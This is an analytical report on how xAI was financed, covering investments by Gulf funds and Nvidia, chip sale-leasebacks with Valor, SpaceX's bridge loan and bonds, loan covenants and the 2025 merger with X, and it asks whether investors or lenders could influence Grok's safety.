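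Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centers or employing people in the country. "We don't do passive investments," he said. Soliman called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". Amin was describing the future fund, not the terms of the xAI purchase, but the xAI deal follows the same pattern. Humain supplied capital, and xAI agreed to put computing in the kingdom.

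### How Nvidia's money comes back

In a supplier investment, a company funds its own customer. Suppose Nvidia pays $2 billion for new xAI shares, and xAI spends the money on Nvidia processors. Nvidia records $2 billion in sales. If the processors cost $600 million to make, Nvidia has spent a net $600 million in cash and owns $2 billion of xAI stock.

Nvidia's $2 billion investment, which comes back to it as payment for processors, is a bargain only if Nvidia would otherwise have struggled to sell them. If another customer would have paid $2 billion for the processors, Nvidia has in effect given up $2 billion in cash for $2 billion in shares, like any other investor. The circular arrangement is therefore worth less to Nvidia when chips are scarce.

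The money can also pass through a separate company. According to Parameter, a special-purpose vehicle raised money to buy Nvidia processors and lease them to xAI over five years.

Nvidia has made many such deals. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026), it spent $17.5 billion on shares in private companies in its last fiscal year, up from $1.5 billion the year before, and drew criticism for investing in customers such as OpenAI. One worry is that a supplier's money can make demand for its products look stronger than it is. Another is that if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the orders and the investment.

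### How much Nvidia put in

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion in xAI's financing, but xAI never published the final amount. The most reliable later figure is from a regulatory filing, which showed that Nvidia held about 122.8 million SpaceX shares on 30 June 2026, worth nearly $21 billion (Doan, 2026, *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares*).

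That is far more shares than $2 billion would have bought in Series E. Tesla paid exactly $2 billion at the Series E price and ended up with 19 million SpaceX shares, less than a sixth of Nvidia's holding. If Nvidia's whole holding came from xAI and cost only $2 billion, Nvidia paid about $11.67 per xAI share, less than Series B investors paid in May 2024.

TechSpot puts Nvidia's investment at $10 billion in January 2026. This figure is much more plausible, but it doesn't explain the whole holding either. xAI shares bought for $10 billion at the Series E price would have become about 95 million SpaceX shares. The other 28 million may date from Series C, since xAI's December 2024 announcement of that round listed Nvidia as an investor. They would have cost about $840 million at the Series C price.

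If the $10 billion figure is right, Nvidia supplied about half of Series E, and Nvidia and Humain together about two-thirds. Unlike most buyers in that round, Nvidia would have been hard to replace. It therefore had its best chance to ask for something in the months before January 2026, when xAI needed both Nvidia's money and its chips.

The other two suppliers, AMD and Cisco, matter less. xAI also named AMD, which designs chips that compete with Nvidia's, as a Series C investor. AMD held about 3.3 million shares of SpaceX, worth $565.5 million, at the end of June, according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Is Everywhere* (2026). Cisco, which makes networking equipment for data centers, invested an undisclosed amount in Series E through its investment arm.

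### What a supplier or a state could withhold

None of these investors has enough votes to affect control of the company. The percentages below are estimates based on SpaceX's third-quarter share counts and on the assumption that each investor still has the shares it last reported.

| Investor | Known xAI rounds | Amount | SpaceX shares | Share of votes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
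| Qatar Investment Authority | C, E | Not public | Not public | – | Wamda; xAI |
| MGX | C, E | Not public | Not public | – | xAI's Series C announcement; xAI |
| Oman Investment Authority | C | Not public | Not public | – | Sertin; Hancock |
| Kingdom Holding | B, C | $800 million | 42.4 million | 0.07% | Asharq Al-Awsat; Arab News |
| Humain | E | $3 billion | About 28.5 million (estimate) | 0.05% | Humain |
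| PIF | Only through Humain | – | 154.1 million, possibly including Humain's | 0.25% | Ehsan |
| Nvidia | C, E | Reportedly $10 billion in E; not public for C | 122.8 million | 0.20% | xAI's Series C announcement; Doan; TechSpot |
| AMD | C | Not public | About 3.3 million | Under 0.01% | xAI's Series C announcement; Benzinga |
| Cisco | E | Not public | Not public | – | xAI |

Nvidia's leverage over xAI comes from its chips. It could delay xAI's orders or give scarce processors to other customers first, which would quickly hinder xAI if it were trying to train a larger model. But Nvidia would lose sales and damage its own investment, which was still worth about $17 billion in mid-November. Its other customers would also worry that it might do the same to them. Nvidia makes more money when laboratories build faster, so it has little commercial reason to ask xAI to slow down, unless a scandal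 at xAI threatened to bring in rules that hurt chip sales generally.

A Gulf state could refuse land, power or permits, but only for xAI projects on its territory. xAI trains its models in Memphis, so losing the Saudi site would reduce its future capacity without disrupting Grok. Saudi leverage would grow if xAI came to rely on a large site in the kingdom. For now, the Saudi company Humain and xAI may need each other about equally, because Humain has billions of dollars of data centers to fill and wants well-known American tenants.

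The planned use of Grok across Saudi Arabia could also give the state influence over xAI as a customer. A government that buys Grok for its offices could demand changes to Grok's answers. Those demands might concern politics or religion more than weapons or deepfakes, so they wouldn't necessarily make Grok safer.

Coverage of these deals does not show that any Gulf investor or chip company set conditions on safety, content or releases. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the contracts are private and the coverage is mostly about money and data-center capacity. But Humain has said publicly that it expects companies to use Saudi data centers in return for its money, and it would have had little reason to hide a demand for safety testing if it had made one.

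## The borrowing: bonds, leased chips and the 2026 bridge loan

SpaceX owed about $39.3 billion in loans, bonds and finance leases at the end of June 2026, according to the brokerage XTB. Finance leases are long leases that accountants treat like loans. Most of this debt began with X or xAI. SpaceX borrowed to pay off what they owed and took on leases for xAI's chips. The lenders' contracts restrict what SpaceX can do.

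The combined accounts in the SpaceX prospectus show how the debt grew across both mergers.

| Date | Debt and finance leases | Largest parts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2024 | $14.2 billion | X's loans, $12.5 billion | SpaceX |
| 31 December 2025 | $23.3 billion | X's loans, $12.5 billion; xAI's 2025 borrowing, $5.0 billion; first Valor lease, $4.5 billion | SpaceX |
| 31 March 2026 | $30.3 billion | Bridge loan, $20.0 billion; two Valor leases, $9.0 billion | SpaceX |
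| 30 June 2026 | $39.3 billion | Bonds, $25.0 billion | XTB; SpaceX |

At the end of 2024, X owed all but $57 million of the loans and bonds in the combined accounts. Pau and Weinberg, who saw a confidential draft of the prospectus, reported that the total grew by nearly two-thirds in 2025. xAI's new borrowing that June and its first chip lease account for the whole increase.

### X's loans from the Twitter purchase

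Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 left a group of banks, led by Morgan Stanley, holding $13 billion of debt, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. Banks usually sell such loans to investment funds soon after a takeover, but these banks couldn't sell theirs until early 2025. Meanwhile, the business they had lent against lost value. SpaceX's accounts show a $3.8 billion write-down in the AI segment for 2023, when that segment was almost entirely X.

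X still owed about $12.5 billion when xAI bought it in March 2025. Roughly half was a floating-rate loan at 6.5 percentage points above SOFR, the standard US benchmark for such loans. The other half had started as two short-term loans whose interest rates rose by half a point every three months, up to caps of 9.5% and 13%. X was replacing them with a longer loan at a fixed 9.5%, and finished in April. X pledged nearly everything it owned as security, and the pledged assets had a book value of $42.1 billion at the end of 2025.

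The rising rates gave X a reason to repay early. Lenders commonly put pressure on borrowers this way, regardless of their views on the borrower's products. The terms that SpaceX disclosed gave the banks no say over what X allowed on its site.

### xAI's $5 billion of loans and notes

Morgan Stanley began offering xAI's own debt to investors on 2 June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The package came to $5 billion in three parts, all due in June 2030:

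| Part | Amount | Interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-rate term loan | $1 billion | 12.5% |
| Floating-rate term loan | $1 billion | SOFR plus 7.25 points |
| Senior secured notes | $3 billion | 12.5% |

The term loans were "first-lien", meaning the lenders had first claim on the pledged property, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*. The law firm also advised on the notes, which were secured too (Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*). SpaceX's accounts don't itemize the pledged property, but they list the companies that guaranteed repayment, including the subsidiaries behind xAI's data centers and their power supply.

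Reports of investor demand conflict. In a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, five people briefed on the sale said high-yield and leveraged-loan investors hadn't shown overwhelming interest. When the sale closed, Morgan Stanley said investors had asked for more debt than was on offer, according to Deccan Herald. Both could be right, because a 12.5% rate can attract buyers who would have refused a lower one. The floating-rate loan may have been hard to sell. In the financial accounts, it still carried $40 million of upfront costs at the end of 2025, ten times as much as the fixed-rate loan of the same size, possibly because xAI had to sell it at a discount.

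If demand was weak, the lenders had a good opportunity to set conditions. The ones they are known to have obtained were financial: a high interest rate, security, guarantees and a penalty for early repayment. When SpaceX paid off the notes in March 2026, the penalty added $518 million to the $3 billion it owed. With interest, the original noteholders earned about 26% in a little over eight months. They were repaid in full even though the scandal over Grok's sexualized images broke during those months.

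### How xAI leases its chips

xAI also raised money through leases with Valor, the firm run by SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. A lease of this kind usually works as follows:

1. An investment firm sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company whose only business is to own the chips. The vehicle raises money from its own shareholders and lenders.
2. The vehicle buys the chips and becomes their legal owner. In xAI's case the seller was CTC, an xAI subsidiary, which then leased the same equipment back.
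3. CTC keeps using the chips and pays rent. The vehicle pays its lenders first and its shareholders with what remains.
4. Another company guarantees the rent. For the Valor leases, the guarantor is SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries.
5. If both CTC and the guarantor fail to pay, the vehicle can take back the chips and sell them or lease them to someone else.

Suppose a vehicle buys $100 million of chips for Lantern, the hypothetical company from earlier, using $40 million from shareholders and $60 million from lenders. Lantern agrees to pay $26 million a year for five years, or $130 million in total. It pays for two years and then collapses. The vehicle still owes its lenders $40 million, but the used chips sell for only $30 million. The lenders lose $10 million, and the shareholders get nothing from the sale. If a healthy parent company had guaranteed the lease, the parent would owe the remaining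 $78 million of rent and bear the loss instead.

SpaceX's guarantee therefore moves most of the risk of an xAI failure from Valor's investors to SpaceX's shareholders. Valor's investors would lose heavily only if neither xAI nor SpaceX could pay.

| Lease | Signed | Total payments over its life | Debt recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | October 2025, amended in November | $6,986 million | $4,507 million at the end of 2025 |
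| Second | January 2026, amended in February | $6,633 million | $5,365 million at the start |
| Third | 24 April 2026 | $6,587 million | Signed after the March 2026 accounts |

The leases commit xAI to payments totaling $20.2 billion. It paid $885 million in 2025 and $1,917 million in the first four months of 2026, which together make up about 14% of that amount.

The prospectus doesn't give an interest rate for the leases, but its figures for the second are enough to estimate one. xAI received $5.4 billion and will pay back $6.6 billion. If it pays in equal monthly amounts over five years, the length of the third lease, the rate is about 8.7%. The true rate is probably higher, because the leases may require large payments at the start. Equal payments on the first two leases would have come to about $900 million in the first four months of 2026, and xAI paid more than twice that.

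In its accounts, SpaceX calls these deals "failed sale-leasebacks" because they don't qualify as sales under accounting rules, not because they fell through. A company can't record a sale if it leases the equipment back for most of the equipment's useful life. SpaceX therefore keeps the chips on its books as property and records the money from Valor as debt, although Valor is the lessor.

The vehicle Parameter described, which would also lease processors to xAI for five years, is probably Valor's. The prospectus doesn't identify the chips' manufacturer or explain how Valor raised the money.

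Valor's two roles create a conflict of interest. Gracias owes a duty to SpaceX's shareholders, who benefit from low rent, but he also runs the firm that collects the rent. SpaceX planned to have its audit committee review deals with directors' companies under a policy it would adopt at the time of the listing, but all three leases had been signed by then. xAI signed the first before SpaceX owned xAI, but SpaceX already controlled the company that signed the third with Valor.

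Valor could in principle stop xAI from training models by taking back the chips it leases to the company, but under an ordinary lease it could do this only if xAI missed payments or broke another term. The prospectus mentions no lease term about how xAI tests or releases Grok.

SpaceX owed $1.2 billion on an older group of finance leases at the end of 2025, at a far higher average rate of 22.6%. The accounts don't identify the equipment or the lessor. The debt probably came from X or xAI, because SpaceX could borrow at much lower rates.

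### The bridge loan

On 2 March 2026, a month after buying xAI, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with more permanent financing. Goldman Sachs led the lenders, which included Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, according to Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan*. The same day, Morgan Stanley was telling X's and xAI's existing lenders that they would be repaid in full, but did not say where the money was coming from, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). The loan became public in April through Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026).

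SpaceX used $18.9 billion of the money to pay off the old debt, including interest due and $1.16 billion in early repayment penalties. The table shows an estimate of a full year's interest on that debt, based on the balances at the end of 2025. The rate for the notes is the stated 12.5%. The other rates are "effective" rates, which include upfront costs spread over the life of the loan.

| Old debt | Amount owed | Rate | Yearly interest |
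| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X floating-rate loan | $6,504 million | 12.40% | $806 million |
| X fixed-rate loan | $5,966 million | 9.80% | $585 million |
| xAI fixed-rate loan | $995 million | 11.91% | $119 million |
| xAI floating-rate loan | $995 million | 12.48% | $124 million |
| xAI notes | $3,000 million | 12.50% | $375 million |
| Total | $17,460 million | 11.5% on average | $2,009 million |

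The bridge loan's effective rate was 4.58% at the end of March. At that rate, the same $17.5 billion would cost about $800 million a year, $1.2 billion less than at the old rates. That is a reduction of about 60%, somewhat more than the half reported in The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. SpaceX needed roughly a year of such savings to recover the penalties. The cash saving was probably smaller than the table suggests, because part of the old effective rates reflected costs that X and xAI had already paid.

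Interest fell because the new lenders were relying on SpaceX as a whole, including its satellite internet business, Starlink, which was profitable, unlike X and xAI. The loan was unsecured, though X, xAI and CTC guaranteed repayment.

The change also weakened the pressure that lenders might have put on xAI. Until March 2026, some lenders depended on X or xAI for repayment, so they would have had reason to worry if a scandal had driven away Grok's customers or led a large country to ban X. The bridge lenders could expect Starlink to keep paying them even if Grok failed.

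### From the bridge loan to bonds

The bridge loan was cheap, but it was due much sooner than the debt it replaced. Most of X's and xAI's debt had been due in 2029 and 2030. SpaceX had to repay $20 billion by September 2027, or by March 2028 if it used both extensions. The contract also required SpaceX to put proceeds from a stock market listing toward the loan within six months of receiving them.

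SpaceX listed in June 2026 but planned to sell bonds to pay off the bridge loan in full and to keep the rest of the proceeds for general purposes, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026). Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) noted that big technology companies were then relying heavily on bonds to pay for AI.

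SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds. SpaceX (2026) announced interest rates ranging from 5.35% on bonds due in 2031 to 6.65% on those due in 2056. The average rate is 5.86%, or about $1.46 billion in interest a year. That is more than the bridge loan cost, but SpaceX doesn't have to repay any of the bonds for five years. At the average bond rate, the $17.5 billion that X and xAI originally owed costs about $1.02 billion a year, half the previous interest bill.

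### The chip financing of late 2026

In early October, SpaceX was in talks to borrow about $40 billion for Nvidia processors, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The plan combined $10 billion of bank loans with $30 billion of investment-grade debt, which credit-rating agencies consider relatively safe. Apollo, a large investment firm, was leading the deal.

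Lenders then reopened negotiations because of turbulence in credit markets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). The talks were about price, and Semafor reported expected yields of 7.75% on the chip-backed debt and 8.3% on its riskiest part, well above the rates on SpaceX's June bonds.

SpaceX announced the agreement on 26 October as a $40 billion chip-leasing deal and called it the largest committed financing of its kind (Miller, 2026, *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*). Musk said he expected the chips in the first half of 2027, according to *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* (Tom's Hardware). By late November, the deal had closed at $44 billion, with Goldman Sachs and BlackRock also involved, according to *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for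 record Nvidia GPU financing* (Udinmwen, 2026).

If SpaceX draws all the money and records it as debt, this deal would more than double the $39.3 billion it owed in June. The deal also gave lenders their best opportunity since xAI's 2025 borrowing to ask for conditions beyond repayment. The reported bargaining was over interest rates, and none of the coverage mentions a condition about Grok.

### What the lenders can forbid

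SpaceX disclosed little about the covenants in X's and xAI's old loans, other than that the companies were meeting them. It gave more detail about the bridge loan, which contained these restrictions:

- limits on pledging property to other lenders
- limits on borrowing by subsidiaries
- a ban on moving Starlink's assets, or other major businesses, outside the group
- limits on changing the nature of SpaceX's business
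- a cap on debt relative to earnings.

These terms ended when SpaceX repaid the loan, but similar ones probably still apply to its separate $1.5 billion credit line. In March 2026, SpaceX's banks agreed to align that credit line's covenants with the bridge loan's.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February put it in technical default on the credit line, the one documented case of xAI causing SpaceX to break a covenant. SpaceX hadn't missed a payment, but the purchase had brought more subsidiary debt than the terms allowed. The banks waived the breach on 2 March, the day SpaceX took out the bridge loan to pay off most of that debt. They had little leverage, since SpaceX hadn't borrowed anything on the credit line. The breach depended only on how much debt the subsidiaries owed, not on how carefully xAI ran its laboratory.

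Lenders can also protect themselves against a change of control, usually through a right to be repaid if someone buys the company. This lets them leave if they don't trust the new owner, but gives them no power over an owner who stays. Twitter had issued $1.7 billion of bonds before Musk bought it in 2022, and the company bought back all but $27 million of them after the takeover.

None of the covenants that SpaceX described concerns product safety. The bridge loan had "customary" covenants and events of default. In most large loans, these include a promise to obey the law and a default if the borrower leaves a big court judgment unpaid, so SpaceX's lenders probably had some version of both. But breaking the promise to obey the law usually matters only if it seriously threatens the borrower's business or its ability to repay. A violation without that effect may give lenders no rights, even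 if it does a lot of harm to the public.

### When a fine would matter to lenders

At best, a lender gets its money back with interest. It gains nothing extra if Grok becomes the world's most popular chatbot, but it can lose a great deal if the borrower goes bankrupt, so lenders tend to dislike large gambles more than shareholders do. In principle, this could lead them to push for caution at an AI laboratory, but only about harms large enough to endanger repayment. They also have little expertise in testing models, and a bond issue's many holders are harder to organize than a few banks.

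The bridge loan's debt limit gives a rough idea of how large a fine would have been needed. SpaceX's debt, minus 85% of its unrestricted cash, could not exceed 3.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs. The limit rose to 4.25 times for a year after a big acquisition.

At the end of March 2026, SpaceX had $30.3 billion of debt and finance leases and $15.9 billion of cash. Subtracting 85% of the cash from the debt and leases leaves $16.8 billion. That is about 2.6 times its 2025 earnings, which were about $6.6 billion before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization, share awards, restructuring and write-downs. The contract may define debt and earnings a little differently.

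A fine paid out of SpaceX's cash would have broken the 3.75 limit at about $9 billion if the contract ignored the fine when measuring earnings, or at about $1.7 billion if the fine counted against earnings. The conditions for a waiver could then have included changes to the product that had caused the fine.

Known penalties are much smaller. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, xAI and Musk €120 million over X's blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. At the end of that year, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for all its probable litigation losses. People who say Grok was used to make sexualized images of them have since sued, and so has the city of Baltimore. SpaceX hasn't estimated what those cases could cost.

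The listing then gave SpaceX far more room under the limit. It had about $100 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, according to XTB, against $39.3 billion of debt. If most of those holdings counted as cash under the contract, even a $10 billion fine wouldn't have broken the limit. The chip financing and heavy spending since then will have used up some of that room, so a very large fine could worry lenders more in 2027 than in the summer of 2026.

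## The 2025 merger with X

xAI took over the social network X on 28 March 2025, in a deal Musk announced on X. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). SpaceX later took on X's debts through xAI. Investors in both xAI and X swapped their shares for shares in a new parent company, and Musk controlled all three companies.

### How the exchange worked

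Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) gave the new parent's name as XAI Holdings. The exchange, as SpaceX describes it in its prospectus, had four parts:

1. Each common share of X became 2.776 common shares of the parent, of the same class.
2. Each share of the existing xAI company became one share of the parent. Preferred shares stayed in the same series.
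3. X already held 250 million xAI shares. The exchange left these out, presumably so that the parent wouldn't issue stock to its own subsidiary.
4. The two old companies became wholly owned subsidiaries of the parent.

Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, so xAI's shareholders would own 71% of the parent company and X's would own 29%. In *All in the Family*, a fairness analysis for the valuation firm Mercer Capital, Davis (2025) gives the same split and notes that X still owned about 12% of xAI, down from 25% before later funding rounds diluted its stake.

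That 12% was worth $9.6 billion, and the $113 billion total includes it twice, once in xAI's price and once in X's. Without the double counting, the combined equity was $103.4 billion, of which X's shareholders contributed $33 billion (32%) and xAI's other shareholders $70.4 billion (68%). If the exchange ratio followed Musk's prices, the real split was therefore closer to 68–32 than 71–29.

### Following $100 million from 2022

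Suppose an investor put $100 million into the Twitter purchase in October 2022 and never bought or sold again.

| Date | Stake | Value | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 0.323% of X | $100 million | Shareholders supplied $31 billion: the $44 billion price less $13 billion of loans |
| Early 2025, after X sold $1 billion of new shares | 0.313% of X | $103 million | X was worth $32 billion before the new money |
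| 28 March 2025 | 0.100% of the combined company | $103 million | X's shareholders received 32% of the parent |
| February 2026, at the price SpaceX paid | 0.088% of the combined company | $207 million | Series D and E buyers other than SpaceX held 12% of the shares |

By the time of the merger, the investor had gained about 3% in almost two and a half years. The later gain is much larger. Multiplying the investor's 0.100% stake by xAI's later value of $236 billion gives $236 million, which is about 14% too high because it ignores dilution from the later rounds. Staff share awards would have diluted the stake a little more.

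### Where the two prices came from

Musk's figure for X matches its valuation in a small share sale. X raised about $1 billion of new equity in early 2025, and Davis puts its value after the sale at $33 billion. The buyers, reportedly including Musk, in effect set the price of the whole company by buying 3% of it. Some of the other buyers may have expected a merger. Bensinger reports in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company* that Prince Alwaleed, a large investor in both companies, said he had requested one.

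xAI's $80 billion rested on less than press reports implied. Series C, its last completed round, had valued it at $50 billion in late 2024, by Davis's figures. In February 2025 it sought another $10 billion at a valuation of $75 billion. Bensinger cited a media report that xAI had raised this money, but Turner (2025), in *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation*, wrote only that Musk had canvassed potential investors. SpaceX's accounts list no such round between Series C and the $6.4 billion Series D, so the sale probably never happened on those terms. That would make Musk's price 60% higher than the last completed one.

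Later sales give the combined valuation some support. If X's 250 million shares were 12% of xAI, each xAI share was worth about $38 in the merger. Series D buyers paid $36.56 a share, probably in the months after the merger, and in June xAI launched a sale of staff shares at a valuation of $113 billion. SpaceX was one of the Series D buyers, so Musk was on both sides of that sale too. The buyers were paying for the combined company, so their price doesn't show how much of its value came from X.

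The prices of X and xAI mattered to shareholders only relative to each other, because doubling both would have left everyone with the same fraction of the parent. An investor with 1% of each company would have owned about 1% of the combined one at any exchange ratio. Overpricing X could hurt only investors who held a larger percentage of xAI than of X. Fidelity, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Vy Capital held both. Nvidia and AMD apparently held only xAI shares, so they had more reason to object.

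### Whether X was worth $33 billion

With its debt included, X's price was $1 billion more than Twitter had cost in 2022, which Gil Luria told Reuters was no coincidence. But the price also included X's xAI shares. Without them the social network was worth $35.4 billion, a fifth less than in 2022, even on Musk's own figures. (Davis calculates a fall of 27%, but by comparing X's value after debt with a purchase price that included debt.)

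Fidelity's published estimates were far lower. Fortune (2024) reported that Fidelity had cut the value of its X stake by almost 79% by the summer of 2024, and that the stake was still down nearly 72% after an increase in October. At those valuations, the investor's original $100 million would have been worth about $21 million in the summer and $28 million in October, five months before it was valued at $103 million in the merger.

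A separate Fortune article (2024) valued all of X at $9.4 billion using Fidelity's numbers. That applies the markdown to the full $44 billion purchase price, but Fidelity's funds held shares in X, so it should apply only to the $31 billion that shareholders supplied. On that basis, X's equity was worth about $6.5 billion in the summer and $8.7 billion in October. Adding back $12 billion of debt values the business at about $21 billion in October, compared with $45 billion in the merger. Between October and the merger, the value of the business roughly doubled while the debt stayed the same, so the equity nearly quadrupled in value.

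Critics see this jump as a rescue of Twitter's backers. Techdirt's *The X/xAI Shell Game* argued that Musk was moving disappointed Twitter investors into the booming AI market, and Bloomberg Law titled its 2025 article *Musk's XAI Deal Offers an Unexpected Win for X Investors*. Revenue figures support the critics. Twitter took in $5.08 billion in 2021, so Musk paid less than nine times its yearly revenue. In 2024 SpaceX's AI segment took in $2.62 billion, nearly all from X, and $35.4 billion was more than 13 times that.

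The deal looks worst when X is valued at Fidelity's October estimate and xAI at its $50 billion Series C valuation. On those figures, X's shareholders should have received about 17% of the combined company, but they received about 32%.

X's lenders had less need for a rescue. The banks had finally sold their loans shortly before the merger, so any benefit to lenders went mainly to the funds that bought the debt.

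There is also a reasonable case for the price. X earned about $1.2 billion in 2024 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, according to marketing material for its loans. That was more than the $818 million Twitter earned in 2021 on a similar measure, although the newer figure may include generous adjustments. The research firm Emarketer expected X's worldwide advertising sales to grow by 16.5% in 2025. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Bloomberg that X gave Grok "a unique advantage" in training data and let xAI restrict other companies' access to that data.

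xAI's own price was no easier to justify. In November 2024 it was on pace for only $100 million in annual sales, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X at $33B valuation* (2025), so Musk had valued it at 800 times its revenue. X's investors brought nearly all of the combined company's revenue and received less than a third of its shares. X looks overpriced against Fidelity's estimates, but if xAI was overpriced as well, it's hard to say which group of shareholders came out behind.

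### Who agreed to the deal

Two companies negotiating a merger normally hire separate advisers because their interests conflict on price. Morgan Stanley advised both X and xAI, according to Davis. Sullivan & Cromwell's *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025) lists Musk, xAI and X as the law firm's clients, all represented by one team. Techdirt also objected that Morgan Stanley was the lead holder of Twitter's acquisition debt, but according to Bensinger, the banks had already sold that debt.

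A board can ask a bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair to shareholders. Davis thought Morgan Stanley had probably not written one, and did not know whether either board had formed a committee of independent directors.

Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies, so he alone could give any shareholder approval the law required. An xAI investor told Bensinger that Musk hadn't asked investors to approve the merger, but had told them that the two companies were already collaborating closely and that the deal would integrate X more deeply with Grok. The investor wasn't surprised, and saw the merger as Musk consolidating his control. It isn't publicly known whether investors also received financial forecasts or an explanation of the prices.

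Musk held a majority, so he didn't need the outside shareholders' support for the merger. If it had required their approval in a binding vote, xAI's investors could have asked for something in return, such as published safety tests, without investing more money.

### The legal test

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts can apply a strict test when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal. Under this "entire fairness" test, the defendants must show that both the price and the process were fair. Judges ask who proposed the deal, who negotiated it, what alternatives the board considered and whether the controller withheld information.

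The controlling shareholder of a Delaware company could traditionally avoid this test by making the deal conditional, from the start, on approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders, according to Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025*. Judges would then generally defer to the board. Delaware loosened the requirement in 2025, and a properly run committee's approval can now be enough for some deals, according to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*.

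But X and xAI were both Nevada corporations, and Nevada law is more lenient toward controlling shareholders. It presumes that directors acted properly and generally holds them liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' legal liability. A shareholder who could show only that X's price was too high would probably lose. A Nevada law, Assembly Bill 239, has also narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders, but it may have come too late to apply to the March 2025 merger.

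A Delaware court applied the state's test to an earlier Musk deal, Tesla's 2016 purchase of the solar company SolarCity. Musk owned about 22% of each company at the time. Tesla's shareholders approved the purchase with 85% in favor, but some of them sued. The judge refused to dismiss the case because Musk had probably controlled Tesla's board, according to Taft's *Delaware Chancery Holds Its Nose*. Musk won in 2022. A stricter law would therefore have made the X merger easier to challenge, but not necessarily easier to overturn.

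No shareholder appears to have sued over the X merger. Davis had found no such lawsuit by the summer of 2025 and suggested that shareholders might have signed agreements that ruled out suing. SpaceX's 2026 accounts don't list one among its significant legal cases either. Investors also had little reason to sue, because the shares roughly doubled in value over the next ten months, which would have made a loss hard to prove.

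### What changed for Grok

Musk said the merger would combine the companies' "data, models, compute, distribution and talent". They already shared much of this. *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that xAI was training its models on X posts and that paying X users had access to Grok. SiliconANGLE cited a report that all of xAI's staff were also X employees, with X laptops and access to X's code. Davis says X had received its original 25% stake in xAI in return for its data.

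The merger mainly gave xAI ownership of things it was already using. While the companies were separate, X could in principle have demanded a better price for its data, which would have benefited its minority shareholders. After the merger, no separate group of X shareholders remained to ask for one. xAI could also have stopped X from selling data to other companies, as Khajuria suggested, but it doesn't seem to have done so on a large scale. X's data licensing revenue rose by $88 million in 2025.

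The merger also let one company decide both when to release a new Grok feature and how prominently X shows it. A feature can therefore reach a very large audience quickly, as Grok's image editing did before the scandal of early 2026. The two businesses also came to share a finance chief. Musk gave the job in October 2025 to Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley executive who had helped with the Twitter purchase, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025).

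xAI's investors also took on the cost of X's legal problems. The European Commission's case against X began before the merger, but the €120 million fine that followed named xAI too. The companies and Musk have challenged the decision in court. X also lost a patent case in April 2025, when a jury awarded $105 million over its video-sharing products, and it has appealed. The AI segment recorded $487 million in restructuring charges that year as well, mainly for settlements with former Twitter employees.

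Grok creates legal risk for X too. Baltimore's lawsuit over Grok's sexualized images names X as well as xAI. Former X shareholders now bear part of the cost of Grok's mistakes, and xAI's original investors bear part of the cost of poor moderation on X. Both groups now have more reason to care about harmful content, but the merger gave them no new power to act on it.

### Whether the benefits appeared

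SpaceX's combined accounts show whether revenue grew in the areas where Musk expected the companies to help each other, but not how much of any growth the merger caused.

| AI segment, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 |
| Change in advertising revenue | – | −595 | +116 |
| Change in subscription revenue | – | +157 | +365 |
| Change in data licensing revenue | – | +90 | +88 |
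| Research and development costs | 186 | 1,176 | 5,064 |
| Operating loss | 3,973 | 1,561 | 6,355 |

Subscriptions are the best evidence that the merger brought a benefit. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew more than twice as much in 2025 as X's subscription revenue had in 2024, as one would expect if X was helping to sell Grok. But the accounts don't separate the two products' revenue, and Grok might have gained many of these customers without the merger, since it was already available on X.

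Advertising sales rose by $116 million in 2025, less than the increase of about $320 million implied by Emarketer's forecast and only a fifth of what X had lost the year before. The segment's revenue rose by $581 million, but the direct cost of providing its services rose by $491 million, mostly because of computing for subscribers.

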